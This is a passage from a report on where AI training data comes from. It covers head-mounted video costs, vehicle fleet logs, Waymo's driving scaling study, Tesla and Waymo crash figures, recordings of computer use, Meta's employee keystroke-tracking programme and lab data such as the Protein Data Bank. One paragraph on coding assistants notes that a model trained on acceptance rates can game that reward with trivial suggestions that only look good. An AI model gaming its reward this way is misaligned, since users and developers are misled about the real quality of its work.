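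Equipment cost is one reason for the difference in supply. Ma and colleagues put even a low-cost teleoperation station at about $20,000. The parts for Ego-OSCAR, an open design for a head-mounted recorder with two cameras, cost less than $200, according to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*.

Processing accounts for much of the remaining cost. Ma and colleagues started with 104,289 hours for *Open-HumanWAM* and kept 50,000, or 48%. Yuan and colleagues kept about 10% of roughly 18,000 hours. At an invented price of $10 per raw hour, a usable hour would cost about $21 at the first rate and $97 at the second, before computing costs.

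The usable share of a dataset depends on the buyer's standards as well as on the video. Zheng and colleagues used all 829 hours of EgoDex, Yuan and colleagues kept 634, and Ma and colleagues kept 335. A seller may therefore count hours as usable that a buyer would reject.

The price should also reflect variety. The everyday recordings in *EgoScale* cover 9,869 places, with about two hours per place. Shops and consumer goods account for 20% of the hours, and homes for less than 10%. The same hours might therefore suit a company building a robot to stock shelves better than one building a robot to clean kitchens.

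## Vehicle logs

A car's log can include the driver's actions, which ordinary first-person video lacks. The car's electronics already carry steering, braking and acceleration signals, so software can record them alongside camera images, speed and position. Robotaxis often add radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. People drive anyway, so the developer pays little beyond the equipment for each recorded demonstration of driving.

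Vehicle logs are difficult to work with because of their volume. Tesla says it has more than three million cars in the United States, which drive over 30 billion miles a year. At 30 miles per hour, that is a billion hours of driving. Assuming each car has eight cameras that each produce 5 megabits of compressed video per second, the fleet would record about 18 billion gigabytes a year.

Most of this video would also teach a model very little. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that driving data consists mostly of uneventful behaviour, such as driving straight. Cars therefore discard nearly everything they record, and the value of a fleet depends on how well its software chooses what to keep.

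### How a fleet selects its data

The details vary between companies, but the procedure usually goes like this:

1. Engineers write triggers, which are rules that mark a moment as worth saving. A trigger might respond to hard braking, a sudden swerve or a driver taking over from the assistance system. Engineers can also send the fleet a trigger for something specific, such as a bicycle on the back of a car, which a model may mistake for a cyclist.
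2. The car runs a new model silently while a person drives. The model receives the same images as the working system but has no control over the car. If its choice differs from the driver's by more than a set amount, the software logs the disagreement. Tesla calls this shadow mode.
3. The car holds its most recent recordings in temporary storage. When a trigger fires, the car saves a short clip that begins before the event and ends after it, then uploads the clip when it has a good connection. Rules on exporting vehicle data, covered in a later section, may limit where the clip can go.
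4. Software on the developer's servers labels the clip with the benefit of hindsight. If a van hides a pedestrian at second four and the pedestrian steps out at second six, the software can work backwards and mark where the pedestrian probably was at second four. Inverse dynamics models have the same advantage.
5. The developer trains a new model on the labelled clips, tests it and sends it to the fleet, where silent testing starts again.

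Triggers for rare events are hard to design. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once every 100,000 miles, and a trigger catches 90% of them but also fires by mistake once every 1,000 miles. Over a billion miles, the fleet would upload about 9,000 correct clips and a million false ones, so the developer would need a second filter to find the 0.9% that are correct. At ten seconds each, the correct clips would total 25 hours.

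A disagreement in silent testing isn't always the model's error, since the driver may have been wrong or both choices may have been safe. If the model and the driver make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to log. The recording also covers only what happened after the driver's choice, so it can't show what the model's choice would have led to. A model that agrees with drivers almost all the time can therefore still make errors that compound once it takes control.

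Developers also need to mix the selected clips with clips of ordinary driving. If half of the training clips show a pedestrian stepping into the road, a model may learn to brake for everyone on the pavement.

### Waymo's scaling study

In June 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo published a study of how driving models improve with size, data and computation. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million weights. Each model takes five seconds of traffic and predicts how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds.

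The models receive a summary of the scene instead of video. Other software produces this summary, which lists the position, speed, direction and size of nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. It is much more compact than video, but any object the software missed is also missing from the training data. The team divided each path into small movements and trained the models, much as language models are trained, to give a high probability to the movement that came next.

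To ensure quality, Baniodeh and colleagues used only driving by Waymo's human safety drivers and left out every mile that the car had driven fully or partly by itself. They took 59.8 million 30-second segments, which come to about 500,000 hours, although their own summary of the data gives 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles. They got 541 million training examples from these segments by starting a new one every 1.5 seconds, so the number of examples in a dataset is a poor measure of how much driving it contains.

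The models' error fell as training computation increased, following a scaling law of the form given earlier, with the number of training calculations in place of the amount of data. The floor could mean that the models were approaching the limit of what anyone can predict about traffic, but the team also suggests other causes, including the limited data, the overlap between examples and the missing visual detail.

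For each amount of computation, *C*, the team looked for the combination of model size and data that gave the lowest error:

**best model size ∝ *C*^0.63**

**best number of training examples ∝ *C*^0.44**

With ten times as much computation, a developer should therefore use a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. The team describes this as growing the model 1.5 times as fast as the data. The exponents are uncertain by about 0.08 and 0.06, so the exact balance could be different.

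For the same amount of computation, the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models and needed more data for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving requires less stored knowledge than language, and that models need a lot of driving data to learn the less common patterns. Small models suit a car, which has to run them on its own computer without delay.

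The team then tested whether lower prediction error leads to better driving. They briefly trained the models to follow a route, then let them drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. Every tenth of a second, the model generated 128 possible paths and the software chose one to follow. A test counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

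Failures fell as the computation used in training increased. But the measure partly depends on how closely a model matches human driving, so a model that waited longer than the human at a junction could fail without doing anything dangerous. The team also says its experiments don't cover a wide enough range to establish a formula for failures.

Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* says its results suggest that more data and computation can improve driving on real roads, but the study tested driving only in simulation. Failures fell as data, model size and computation increased together, so the study doesn't show what more data alone would achieve.

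DriveGPT, a 2024 model by Huang and others with a similar design, learned from more than 100 million driving demonstrations. According to Baniodeh and colleagues, DriveGPT also improved with scale, but its developers had too little computing power to search fully for the best balance between model size and amount of data. The developers' evidence that it could drive well in simulation was qualitative. Both projects found that performance improves with scale, but Waymo's provides stronger evidence that scale reduces driving failures.

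### What other road users add

A car also records the vehicles around it. To measure how useful these observations are for training, Baniodeh and colleagues trained models without the paths of Waymo's own cars, then tested how well the models predicted those paths. Ten miles of observing other road users reduced the error as much as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers.

If a car observed five other vehicles for every mile it drove, the five observed miles would be worth between 1 and 1.5 demonstrated miles. They could then double the value of the log if the values of observed and demonstrated miles could simply be added together. They may not add up that way, because all six vehicles are in the same traffic.

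The exchange rate is also based entirely on traffic recorded by Waymo's own cars and sensors. Footage from a cheap dashboard camera gives less accurate positions, so it may be worth less to a buyer.

### What a billion miles contains

Driving a billion miles at an assumed 30 miles per hour takes about 33 million hours, some 66 times the driving time in Waymo's study. The ratio in miles is higher, at 179, because the cars in the study averaged only about 12.5 miles per hour. A seller with mostly motorway driving can therefore make an archive look larger by quoting miles, so a buyer should ask for hours as well.

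Only the driving data that the fleet uploads can be used for training. To match Waymo's 500,000 hours, the fleet would have to upload 1.5% of its driving, or 54 seconds of every hour. If it uploaded 0.1%, the billion miles would yield 33,000 hours, about a fifteenth of Waymo's dataset.

Those 33,000 hours could still be more useful than a random sample of the same size. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Zheng and others (not the *EgoScale* team) used 30,000 hours of driving and found large gains from increasing the share of rare scenarios. A buyer therefore also needs to know which events the uploaded hours contain.

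### Does the largest fleet win?

The argument for having the largest fleet relies on a deployment loop, in which using a product yields data that improves it, and the improvement brings more use. The most obvious test is to compare Tesla with Waymo. Tesla has far more cars on the road, but Waymo has far more experience of driving with nobody at the wheel. Tesla's customers use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives while they watch and take over if necessary.

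The table's figures for Tesla's supervised miles come from the Russian article *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026). The figures for Tesla's driverless miles and injuries come from Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), and its fleet size comes from UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles*. Waymo's fleet size comes from Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026), and the other Waymo figures come from El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

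| Measure | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with a supervising driver | About 10 billion (October 2026) | Outside its driverless safety figures |
| Driverless miles | 3.1 million (to 18 October 2026) | 271.3 million (to the end of June 2026) |
| Robotaxis | More than 1,300 (December 2026), possibly including cars with safety monitors | About 4,000 (October 2026) |
| Injury record | No injuries in crashes where the robotaxi made first contact | 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever caused them |
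| Company's estimate for human drivers | About 2.9 injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 injury crashes per million miles |

Tesla has the larger fleet, but Waymo's driverless total in June was about 87 times Tesla's in October, partly because Waymo started earlier. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a public driverless service in 2020, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. Tesla launched its robotaxis in 2025.

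Tesla's driverless mileage is growing quickly from a low base. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that it rose from 380,000 miles in late July to a million by 3 September. In December, Tesla claimed more than 10 million "autonomous" robotaxi miles, but UA.News notes that this figure may include supervised rides. Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles every three months, and Stumpf cites a report that the company plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

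### Why the crash rates don't compare

Tesla's injury count of zero isn't directly comparable with Waymo's rate of 0.67, which includes injury crashes regardless of fault. Tesla Mag describes a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi, and someone in the SUV went to hospital. Tesla left this crash out of its injury count because the robotaxi hadn't made first contact.

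Even if both companies counted in the same way, Tesla's robotaxis have driven too few miles to show that they are safer than Waymo's. With no injuries in 3.1 million miles, their true rate could plausibly still be as high as 3 ÷ 3.1, or about one per million miles, and Waymo's rate falls within that range.

Waymo's safety record is better supported. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, studied 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate of crashes serious enough for a police report as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The institute could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company had supplied its mileage.

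Waymo's comparison depends on an adjustment for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) puts the correction at 32%. Without it, the company's claimed reduction of 82% would still be large, at roughly three-quarters.

Raw crash counts can make a robotaxi company look worse than it is. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles of Tesla's early robotaxi service, or one every 57,000 miles. Companies have to report even minor contact to the US road safety agency, and the insurers' institute found that only 22% of 736 reported incidents involving automated vehicles would likely have led to a police report. If the same share applied to Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes would have led to one, or one crash every 260,000 miles. That is close to the human rate in the institute's study.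 Three crashes are too few for a firm conclusion, though, and safety monitors may have prevented others.

Newer reports also give crash counts without the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) relays a count of eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's service with the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel. AutoGuide's AI-assisted article *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) attributes four of them to test cars with drivers. The other four happened at 5 miles per hour or less and injured nobody. Calculating a rate from the count would require the mileage of both groups.

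Supervised driving is even harder to judge, because the driver can prevent the software's mistakes from becoming crashes. The Russian article repeats the claim that Tesla's supervised system is seven times safer than a human driver, but this figure measures the safety of the software and an attentive person together. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a critical newsletter, argues that crashes have recently risen faster than miles driven. It also reports that city driving grew from 36% to 42% of those miles, which could explain part of the increase.

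### The best case for each fleet

Tesla's advantage is the breadth of its driving. If an unusual event happens once in ten million miles, Tesla's cars, which drive 30 billion miles a year, would encounter it about 3,000 times a year, in different weather and on different roads. Waymo's fleet, which drives about 200 million miles a year, would encounter it about 20 times. When Tesla's customers take over from the supervised system, they can also supply corrections of the kind DAgger uses, at a scale no robotics company can match.

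Those supervised miles are less useful as demonstrations, because when the software drives well for an hour without the customer intervening, the log mostly shows the software's own behaviour. Waymo excluded such driving from its study, and by that standard the ten billion supervised miles would contain almost no demonstrations. Tesla also has billions of miles of ordinary human driving, but its quality varies much more than that of driving by trained safety drivers.

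The case for Waymo is that each mile its cars drive provides more information. Lidar measures the distance to an object directly, so software can label a scene more accurately. Because nobody is at the wheel to correct them, driverless cars also reach the situations that their own decisions lead to. When one stalls at a junction, its log records a failure that silent testing might never have found.

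### Other explanations

Tesla and Waymo differ in too many ways for anyone to attribute their results to data alone. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar (Boshouwers, *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*). Better sensors could prevent a crash even if both companies had trained on the same recordings. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also argue that comparing new, well-equipped cars with the average car on the road mainly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking.

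Waymo and Tesla also differ in how they use maps. Waymo sends cars with drivers to map a city before it opens a driverless service there, so its system doesn't have to work out every road layout from its sensors. A customer's Tesla may have to drive on a road that hasn't been mapped this way.

A company's results can vary by operating area. In the insurers' study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, although the Austin sample was small. About 68% of Tesla's driverless miles to mid-October were in Austin. Waymo's own figures cover five areas, but its service is expanding, so the established areas may not represent it for long. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes a single week of this expansion.

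A cautious company can also improve its crash rate by avoiding difficult roads. Waymo suspended its freeway service in May 2026 because of problems around construction sites, according to the Arizona news article *Data*. Tesla kept safety monitors in its robotaxis at first, then removed them from most of its service outside the San Francisco Bay Area. These decisions affect the number of driverless miles and crashes, whatever the quality of the training data.

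The comparison therefore refutes only the simplest version of the claim, that the company with the most miles will be first to drive safely without a human driver. Tesla's larger fleet may still be useful, and Waymo might benefit from one too. A better test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on clips from a tenth of a fleet and the other on clips from the whole fleet, then compare them on the same roads with the same sensors.

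### Uses beyond driving

There is little evidence that driving data helps systems that don't drive. Waymo says its findings apply to similar planning tasks in robotics, but its study covered only driving models. The study's method of balancing model size against the amount of data could help a robot developer, even if the logs don't. The next section describes FDM-1, which was used to test transfer in the opposite direction, from computer recordings to driving.

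Driving logs contain general information about how objects move and how people react to each other. But they record a narrow set of actions, mostly steering and changes of speed, and nothing about grasping or contact. Developers can use them to train models that generate driving scenes (covered in a later section), but those scenes are also mainly useful for driving.

A robot developer considering such an archive can train one model on a sample of its driving video and another on the same amount of ordinary video, then train both on the same robot demonstrations. If the first model doesn't do better on the robot's tasks, the driving video isn't worth a higher price than ordinary video.

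## Recordings of people using computers

Recording computer work requires no camera or sensor, because every click and key press already passes through the operating system. An agent can use the same pointer, keyboard and screen as a person, so developers don't have to translate a hand's movements into a robot gripper's. But developers lack logs of people's clicks and key presses. Standard Intelligence says that the largest open dataset of computer use contains less than 20 hours of video at 30 frames per second, while people have put millions of hours of screen video online without such logs.

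### Three kinds of recording

A program on the worker's computer records each key press, click and mouse movement with its time, and takes screenshots. Together, these records form a demonstration that an agent can learn from directly by imitation.

Screen video, such as a spreadsheet tutorial on YouTube, is a passive recording that doesn't log the user's actions. A click may be visible only as a menu opening, so an inverse dynamics model has to infer the actions before an AI can be trained to imitate them.

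The usage records of an AI product are a form of experience in which the model acts first and the user judges the action. For example, when a coding assistant suggests the next few lines of a program, the product can store the code the model received, its suggestion and the programmer's response.

| Source | Contents | Who usually holds it | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input logs with screenshots | Exact clicks, keys and timing, with pictures of the screen | Employers, data-collection firms, AI developers | How to carry out tasks in particular software |
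| Screen video | The screen, often with a spoken explanation | Video platforms and people who make tutorials | What many programs look like and which steps usually follow each other |
| Usage records of AI products | The user's request or file, the model's output and the user's response | The company that runs the product | Which outputs users accept |

### Learning from tutorial videos

At the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, turned YouTube tutorials into training data for an agent:

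1. They searched for software tutorials. If at least 80% of a sample from a channel was suitable, they took the whole channel. This gave them 55,000 videos, or about 10,000 hours.
2. A program looked for the mouse cursor and kept stretches of at least six seconds in which it appeared in 80% of frames or more. That left 7,377 hours.
3. One model marked when each action happened and whether it was a click, a scroll or something else. Another worked out the details, such as the position of the click or the text typed. The first of these models learned from 154 hours of screen video with input logs.
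4. GPT-5 wrote a short reason for each action, based on the screen before and after it and on what the presenter said at around that time.
5. The team processed 39,000 videos in this way and obtained 1.52 million steps. They trained a model with seven billion weights on these steps, then on human demonstrations.

Lu and colleagues tested the agent on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld with 369 tasks on a Linux desktop. With a limit of 50 actions per task, an agent trained only on the human demonstrations completed 9.3% of the tasks, and the agent that had learned from video first completed 15.8%. With a limit of 20 actions, the video-trained agent completed 14.1%, while the other stayed at 9.3%. They think the videos taught the agent to keep going for longer, since each video contains 39 steps on average. Training on half of the video raised the score to 13.3%, so the second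 half added less than the first.

The labels were far from accurate. On test recordings, the first labelling model found 70% of all actions but only 8% of key presses other than typing. People checked 500 of the second model's answers and judged 65.8% correct. These rates suggest that roughly half of the actions in the videos reached the training data with usable details. The agent improved anyway, perhaps because its second stage of training used clean recordings. GPT-5's written reasons may also have helped, because they can add knowledge that the videos don't contain.

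Song and colleagues trained their labeller, an inverse dynamics model, on 600,000 examples produced by automatic browsing, and got better labels. The model identified 91.7% of 600 browser actions it hadn't seen completely correctly. Its accuracy could be lower on desktop programs, which appear in many of the 53,125 videos it then labelled.

They also measured how much accurate labels matter by having UI-TARS, an existing computer-use agent, label the same videos. Its labels were only 72.3% correct on the browser test. Training UI-TARS on them lowered its score on OSWorld-Verified from 27.3% to 23.8%, while training it on the better labels raised it to 31.1%. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model with little training on computer use, improved from 1.9% to 5.4% with the poor labels and to 13.0% with the better ones. Poor labels can therefore improve a weak model but harm a more capable one, especially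 one trained on its own errors, as UI-TARS was here.

The table gives scores on OSWorld-Verified with up to 50 actions per task. Song and colleagues gave each of the last two systems a few labelled videos of similar tasks as examples while it worked, and didn't train either one.

| Agent | Without video | With video | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, Song and colleagues | 1.9% | 13.0% | 11.1 points |
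| Qwen2.5-VL after human demonstrations, Lu and colleagues | 9.3% | 15.8% | 6.5 points |
| UI-TARS, Song and colleagues | 27.3% | 31.1% | 3.8 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, Song and colleagues | 43.9% | 45.5% | 1.6 points |
| Jedi with OpenAI's o3, Song and colleagues | 50.6% | 52.8% | 2.2 points |

The weakest agents gained the most. Claude completed about six more tasks, which could be luck. The two studies also measured different starting scores for the same untrained Qwen model (1.9% and 4.5%), so small differences between their results mean little.

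None of the agents trained on video came close to Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 43.9% without help from these videos. All the systems in the table date from 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations. Before paying for a video archive, a developer should measure how much a sample of it improves a current agent. If the pattern in the table continues, the gain will be small.

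### FDM-1

Standard Intelligence trained its model FDM-1 on part of its 11 million hours of screen recordings and says this removes the shortage of data for computer use. All the results are the company's own, and it gives no OSWorld score to compare with those of the agents above.

The company first trained an inverse dynamics model on the 40,000 hours of recordings from its contractors. This model receives all the frames of a clip, with a blank in place of each action. It fills in the actions it can predict with the most confidence, then uses those predictions to help fill in the rest. For example, when someone pastes a paragraph, the model can infer that they copied it minutes earlier.

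Processing long recordings also required better video compression. Many agents work from single screenshots, which don't show what happens while someone drags an object or rotates a 3D model. Standard Intelligence reports that its encoder needs about 5.6 tokens per frame, compared with about 556 for other models. Screen recordings are hard to compress this much because the amount of information in a frame varies widely, from almost none in a blank desktop to a great deal in a page of small print. The company trained the encoder with a prediction task related to the one used for V-JEPA 2, and says the encoder can still read the text.

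FDM-1 itself learned to predict the next key press or mouse movement from earlier frames and actions. Because a mouse can move any number of pixels between frames, the software sorts horizontal and vertical movements into 49 ranges each, narrow for small movements and wide for large ones. Unlike most computer-use agents, FDM-1 didn't start from a language model and doesn't write out its reasoning.

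The company compared models trained on inferred actions with models trained on the contractors' logs, using 5,000 attempts per task. The models trained on inferred actions did better at hitting targets, remembering symbols and operating on-screen controls. They improved more slowly at typing and remembering words, which the company attributes to labelling errors. The test doesn't show that inferred labels are as good as logged ones, because there was much more inferred data and the models trained on logs soon had to reuse theirs. But it suggests that a developer with a limited budget for logs should spend it on work that involves a lot of typing.

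In one demonstration, FDM-1 makes a gear in the 3D program Blender. The company used virtual computers that it can copy at any point and restart from there, so the video doesn't show how often the model succeeds on its first try.

The company let FDM-1 steer a car with the arrow keys through a web page. After training on less than an hour of driving data, it made the turns around a block in San Francisco. At the start of this training, it chose correctly between left, right and no key 50% of the time, well above a version that had the video encoder but no training on internet video. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and always choosing the most common option could do better. FDM-1's advantage over the other version is some evidence that computer recordings give a model a head start on a very different control task. Without a count of attempts or human interventions, the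 demonstration isn't evidence that the model can drive safely.

### How a coding assistant learns from its users

A coding product can turn each response into a score. Suppose that an accepted suggestion earns 1 point, a rejected one loses half a point and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, its expected score is:

***p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 0.5 = 1.5*p* − 0.5**

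The expected score is positive only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is more than a third. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected score of 0.1, and one with a 20% chance has an expected score of −0.2. Reinforcement learning on these scores therefore teaches the model what to suggest and when to suggest nothing. A larger penalty for rejection would make it suggest less often.

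The developer then releases the improved model and collects responses to its new suggestions. Old records gradually become less useful for this purpose because they contain reactions to suggestions the current model might no longer make. A company with many daily users can quickly collect new records, which gives it an advantage over a company that buys last year's.

An accepted suggestion may still be wrong. Programmers might accept a short, obvious line more readily than a difficult one, so a model can raise its acceptance rate by finishing words and closing brackets. A better measure would also count whether the code was still there an hour later and whether it passed the program's tests. If acceptance rises but programmers delete more of the accepted code, the model is learning to make suggestions that only look good at first. The records also can't show how programmers would have reacted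 to suggestions they never saw.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026, Meta told its employees in the United States that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in certain work applications and websites, with occasional screenshots for context, according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026). An internal announcement said that AI models were good at research and coding but still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, according to Mathur's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). This was a sensible reason to want input logs, since Lu and colleagues' labeller could find few key presses in video.

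Employees couldn't opt out at first. In May, flyers calling the software an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" appeared in several US offices and urged staff to sign a petition, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). Staff worried that the program would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared it would help build their replacements. IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme* adds that the software drained batteries and used a lot of internet data.

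By early June, the petition had more than 1,500 signatures, and Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also request an exemption, according to a memo obtained by the BBC and cited in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Hale (2026), in *We have heard your concerns*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request. The petition eventually gathered more than 1,800 signatures.

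Meta suspended the programme on 22 June, after an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* cites a security notice reporting 45,000 exposed tables, whose contents included private conversations, performance data and full prompts to AI systems. TechRadar's *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* reports allegations that the data also included tax and medical information and that Meta had stored it without encryption. Some employees said the software was still running during the suspension. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

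There is no public evidence that Meta trained a released model on the recordings. According to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, which relays Business Insider, a Meta manager said in July that the company hadn't used them for its latest models. The same month, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth told staff that the data had been more useful than expected. Both statements could be true if Meta used the data only in experiments or to design practice tasks. As of mid-September, the programme was still suspended but not formally cancelled. Meta said participation would be optional if the programme returned.

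### Human logs or practice?

A developer can spend money on recordings of people or on software environments where an agent practises by trial and error. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) argues that practice now matters more, and that recordings are most useful as material for building these environments. It describes three ways to use the recordings.

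A recording can make a practice task realistic. People who invent tasks often make them difficult in unnatural ways or explain far too much. Kan and colleagues criticise a test task that gives the agent more than 1,000 words of instructions for planning a trip. In a real office, much of the work would be finding those details in emails and messages. A recording of someone doing the job would include that search.

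Recordings can also help grade an AI agent's work. If thousands of people do roughly the same task, their recordings show the range of acceptable ways to do it. A language model can turn the recordings into a draft list of criteria, which an expert then corrects and weights. In other cases, the end of a detailed recording shows what the finished work should look like, so a program can check whether the agent reached the same result. For an invoice, the program might compare the recipient, the total and the payment status.

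Practice tasks are expensive to build. Kan and colleagues say that leading developers pay $5,000 or more for one decent coding task. At AgentNet's annotation cost of $1.45 per task, $5,000 would pay for about 3,400 demonstrations. But an agent can attempt a practice task thousands of times and learn from its own mistakes.

Liu and colleagues are less confident that practice will replace recordings. They point out that practice requires complex interactive environments that are hard to build in large numbers, so training on demonstrations remains a primary approach. Some software is particularly hard to practise on. For example, an agent can't learn by trial and error on a bank's live payment system, and a copy may not behave like the original.

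As in Minecraft, an agent has to succeed occasionally before practice can teach it much. If it gets 64 attempts at each task and has a 1% chance of success per attempt, it will succeed at least once on 47% of tasks. If demonstrations raise that chance to 5%, it will succeed at least once on 96% of them. A modest improvement from human logs can therefore make many more practice tasks useful.

No published experiment has compared the two approaches on the same budget. Kan and colleagues were giving an opinion in an industry newsletter, and their July article treats Meta's programme as a current advantage, although Meta had suspended it more than two weeks earlier. Still, the OSWorld results fit their view, because human recordings helped weak agents much more than strong ones. A developer with a weak agent, or with unusual software that is new to the agent, should start with logs. A developer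 with a capable agent will probably gain more from practice, and should judge a set of recordings partly by how many realistic practice tasks it could provide.

### How computer recordings fail

Passwords are a greater risk in keystroke logs than in screen video, because a password field usually shows dots on the screen while the log contains every character. The collector should turn off recording in password fields and sensitive applications, then test the filter by typing an invented password and card number on a recorded computer and searching the dataset for them. If either appears, the filter has failed. Meta's experience suggests also testing whether an ordinary employee's account can open the data and whether the pause button stops the recording.

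Logs also leave out intentions. A click on cell D14 could mean that the bookkeeper was correcting an error, checking a total or clicking the wrong cell. A model trained on logs may take steps that each look plausible but do the wrong job when the instructions change. Written reasons for the actions can help. When Song and colleagues gave o3 only the frames of similar videos, its score stayed at 21.8%. Adding the actions raised it to 23.0%, and adding reasons written by another model raised it to 24.3%.

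Generated reasons may be wrong, however, so a collector should have the workers check a sample while they still remember the task. It may be easier to ask them for a one-line description before the work begins. Logs without descriptions are still useful for the kind of pre-training Liu and colleagues tested, which used 320,000 screen changes and no task instructions.

An agent trained on recordings from one company can also learn habits that don't work elsewhere. Employees may use internal tools that no customer has, or follow approval steps that exist only in their office. The operating system matters too. On a test of Windows and Mac tasks, Liu and colleagues' agent scored 64.9% after training on 2,000 Windows and Mac recordings, but only 56.9% after training on 5,000 Linux recordings. A buyer can check for this problem by leaving one application out of training, then testing the agent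 on that application and on a newer version of one that was included. If the agent clicks where a button used to be, it has learned the layout of the recorded screens rather than how to find the button.

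## Data from laboratory instruments

A laboratory instrument usually records the result of an experiment but not how the scientist carried it out. An X-ray diffractometer produces a list of angles and intensities, from which a chemist works out how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. A spectrometer measures which wavelengths a sample absorbs or emits, a sequencer records the order of bases in DNA, and a microscope produces images. A model can learn what causes a result only if each reading is stored with the conditions of the experiment that produced it.

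If a microscope image shows shrunken cells, a drug may have shrunk them, but the image doesn't show which drug the scientist added, at what dose or how long before. A control, which is an image of untreated cells taken the same day, helps show whether the cells would have shrunk without a drug. Records of drugs that had no effect matter too, because a model trained only on data from effective drugs may predict that every drug works.

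### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive in which scientists have deposited protein structures since 1971. The archive held more than 170,000 structures at the time of training, according to *Structural biology*.

Many of these were structures of the same proteins. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* reports that in 2021 the archive had just over 180,000 structures of about 55,000 distinct proteins, or 3.3 per protein. For the first AlphaFold, the developers kept only representatives of groups of similar proteins, which left 29,427 structures for training and 1,820 for testing, according to *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies*. This dataset is much smaller than the robot and driving datasets described earlier, but AlphaFold2's predictions now cover about 200 million proteins.

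The shared format made this small collection unusually useful. Each entry gives the protein's sequence and the positions of its atoms in a standard file, so developers can train a model to predict the structure from the sequence. Without a common format, they would first have had to reconcile the files and conventions of thousands of laboratories. Scientists had also already done the slow work of turning raw measurements into structures.

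The field also had an agreed test, CASP. Every two years, its organisers give research groups the sequences of proteins whose structures aren't yet public, then compare the predictions with the measured structures, so nobody can do well by memorising the archive. In the 2018 round, the first AlphaFold came top, with accurate structures for 24 of the 43 protein sections that had no known relative to copy from. In the next round, AlphaFold2 beat the other methods by a wide margin, according to *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction*.

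Even this archive contains mistakes. *Using deep-learning predictions reveals a large number of register errors* compared deposited structures with AlphaFold2's predictions to find places where a scientist had traced the protein's chain but assigned amino acids to the wrong positions. A model trained on an archive can therefore help correct it if most of the entries are right.

Materials science has no equivalent of CASP. In November 2026 the startup Discovered Materials offered $1 million in prizes for five open problems, partly to give the field a measure of progress. Fernholz reports in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that the startup's co-founder, Advaith Sridhar, said materials science problems are harder to specify than mathematical ones, which have yes-or-no answers. A developer who collects a large materials dataset may therefore find it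 hard to show that a model has learned anything useful from it.

### How an automated laboratory works

The Protein Data Bank took decades to fill. An automated laboratory tries to produce data faster by letting software choose each experiment and robots carry it out. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe A-Lab at Berkeley, which makes powders by heating mixtures of simpler ones:

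1. The researchers choose target compounds that calculations predict to be stable.
2. A model trained on published recipes proposes up to five recipes for each target, and a second model proposes a temperature.
3. Robots weigh and mix the ingredients, heat them in a furnace and grind the product.
4. A diffractometer measures the powder, and software estimates which compounds it contains and in what proportions.
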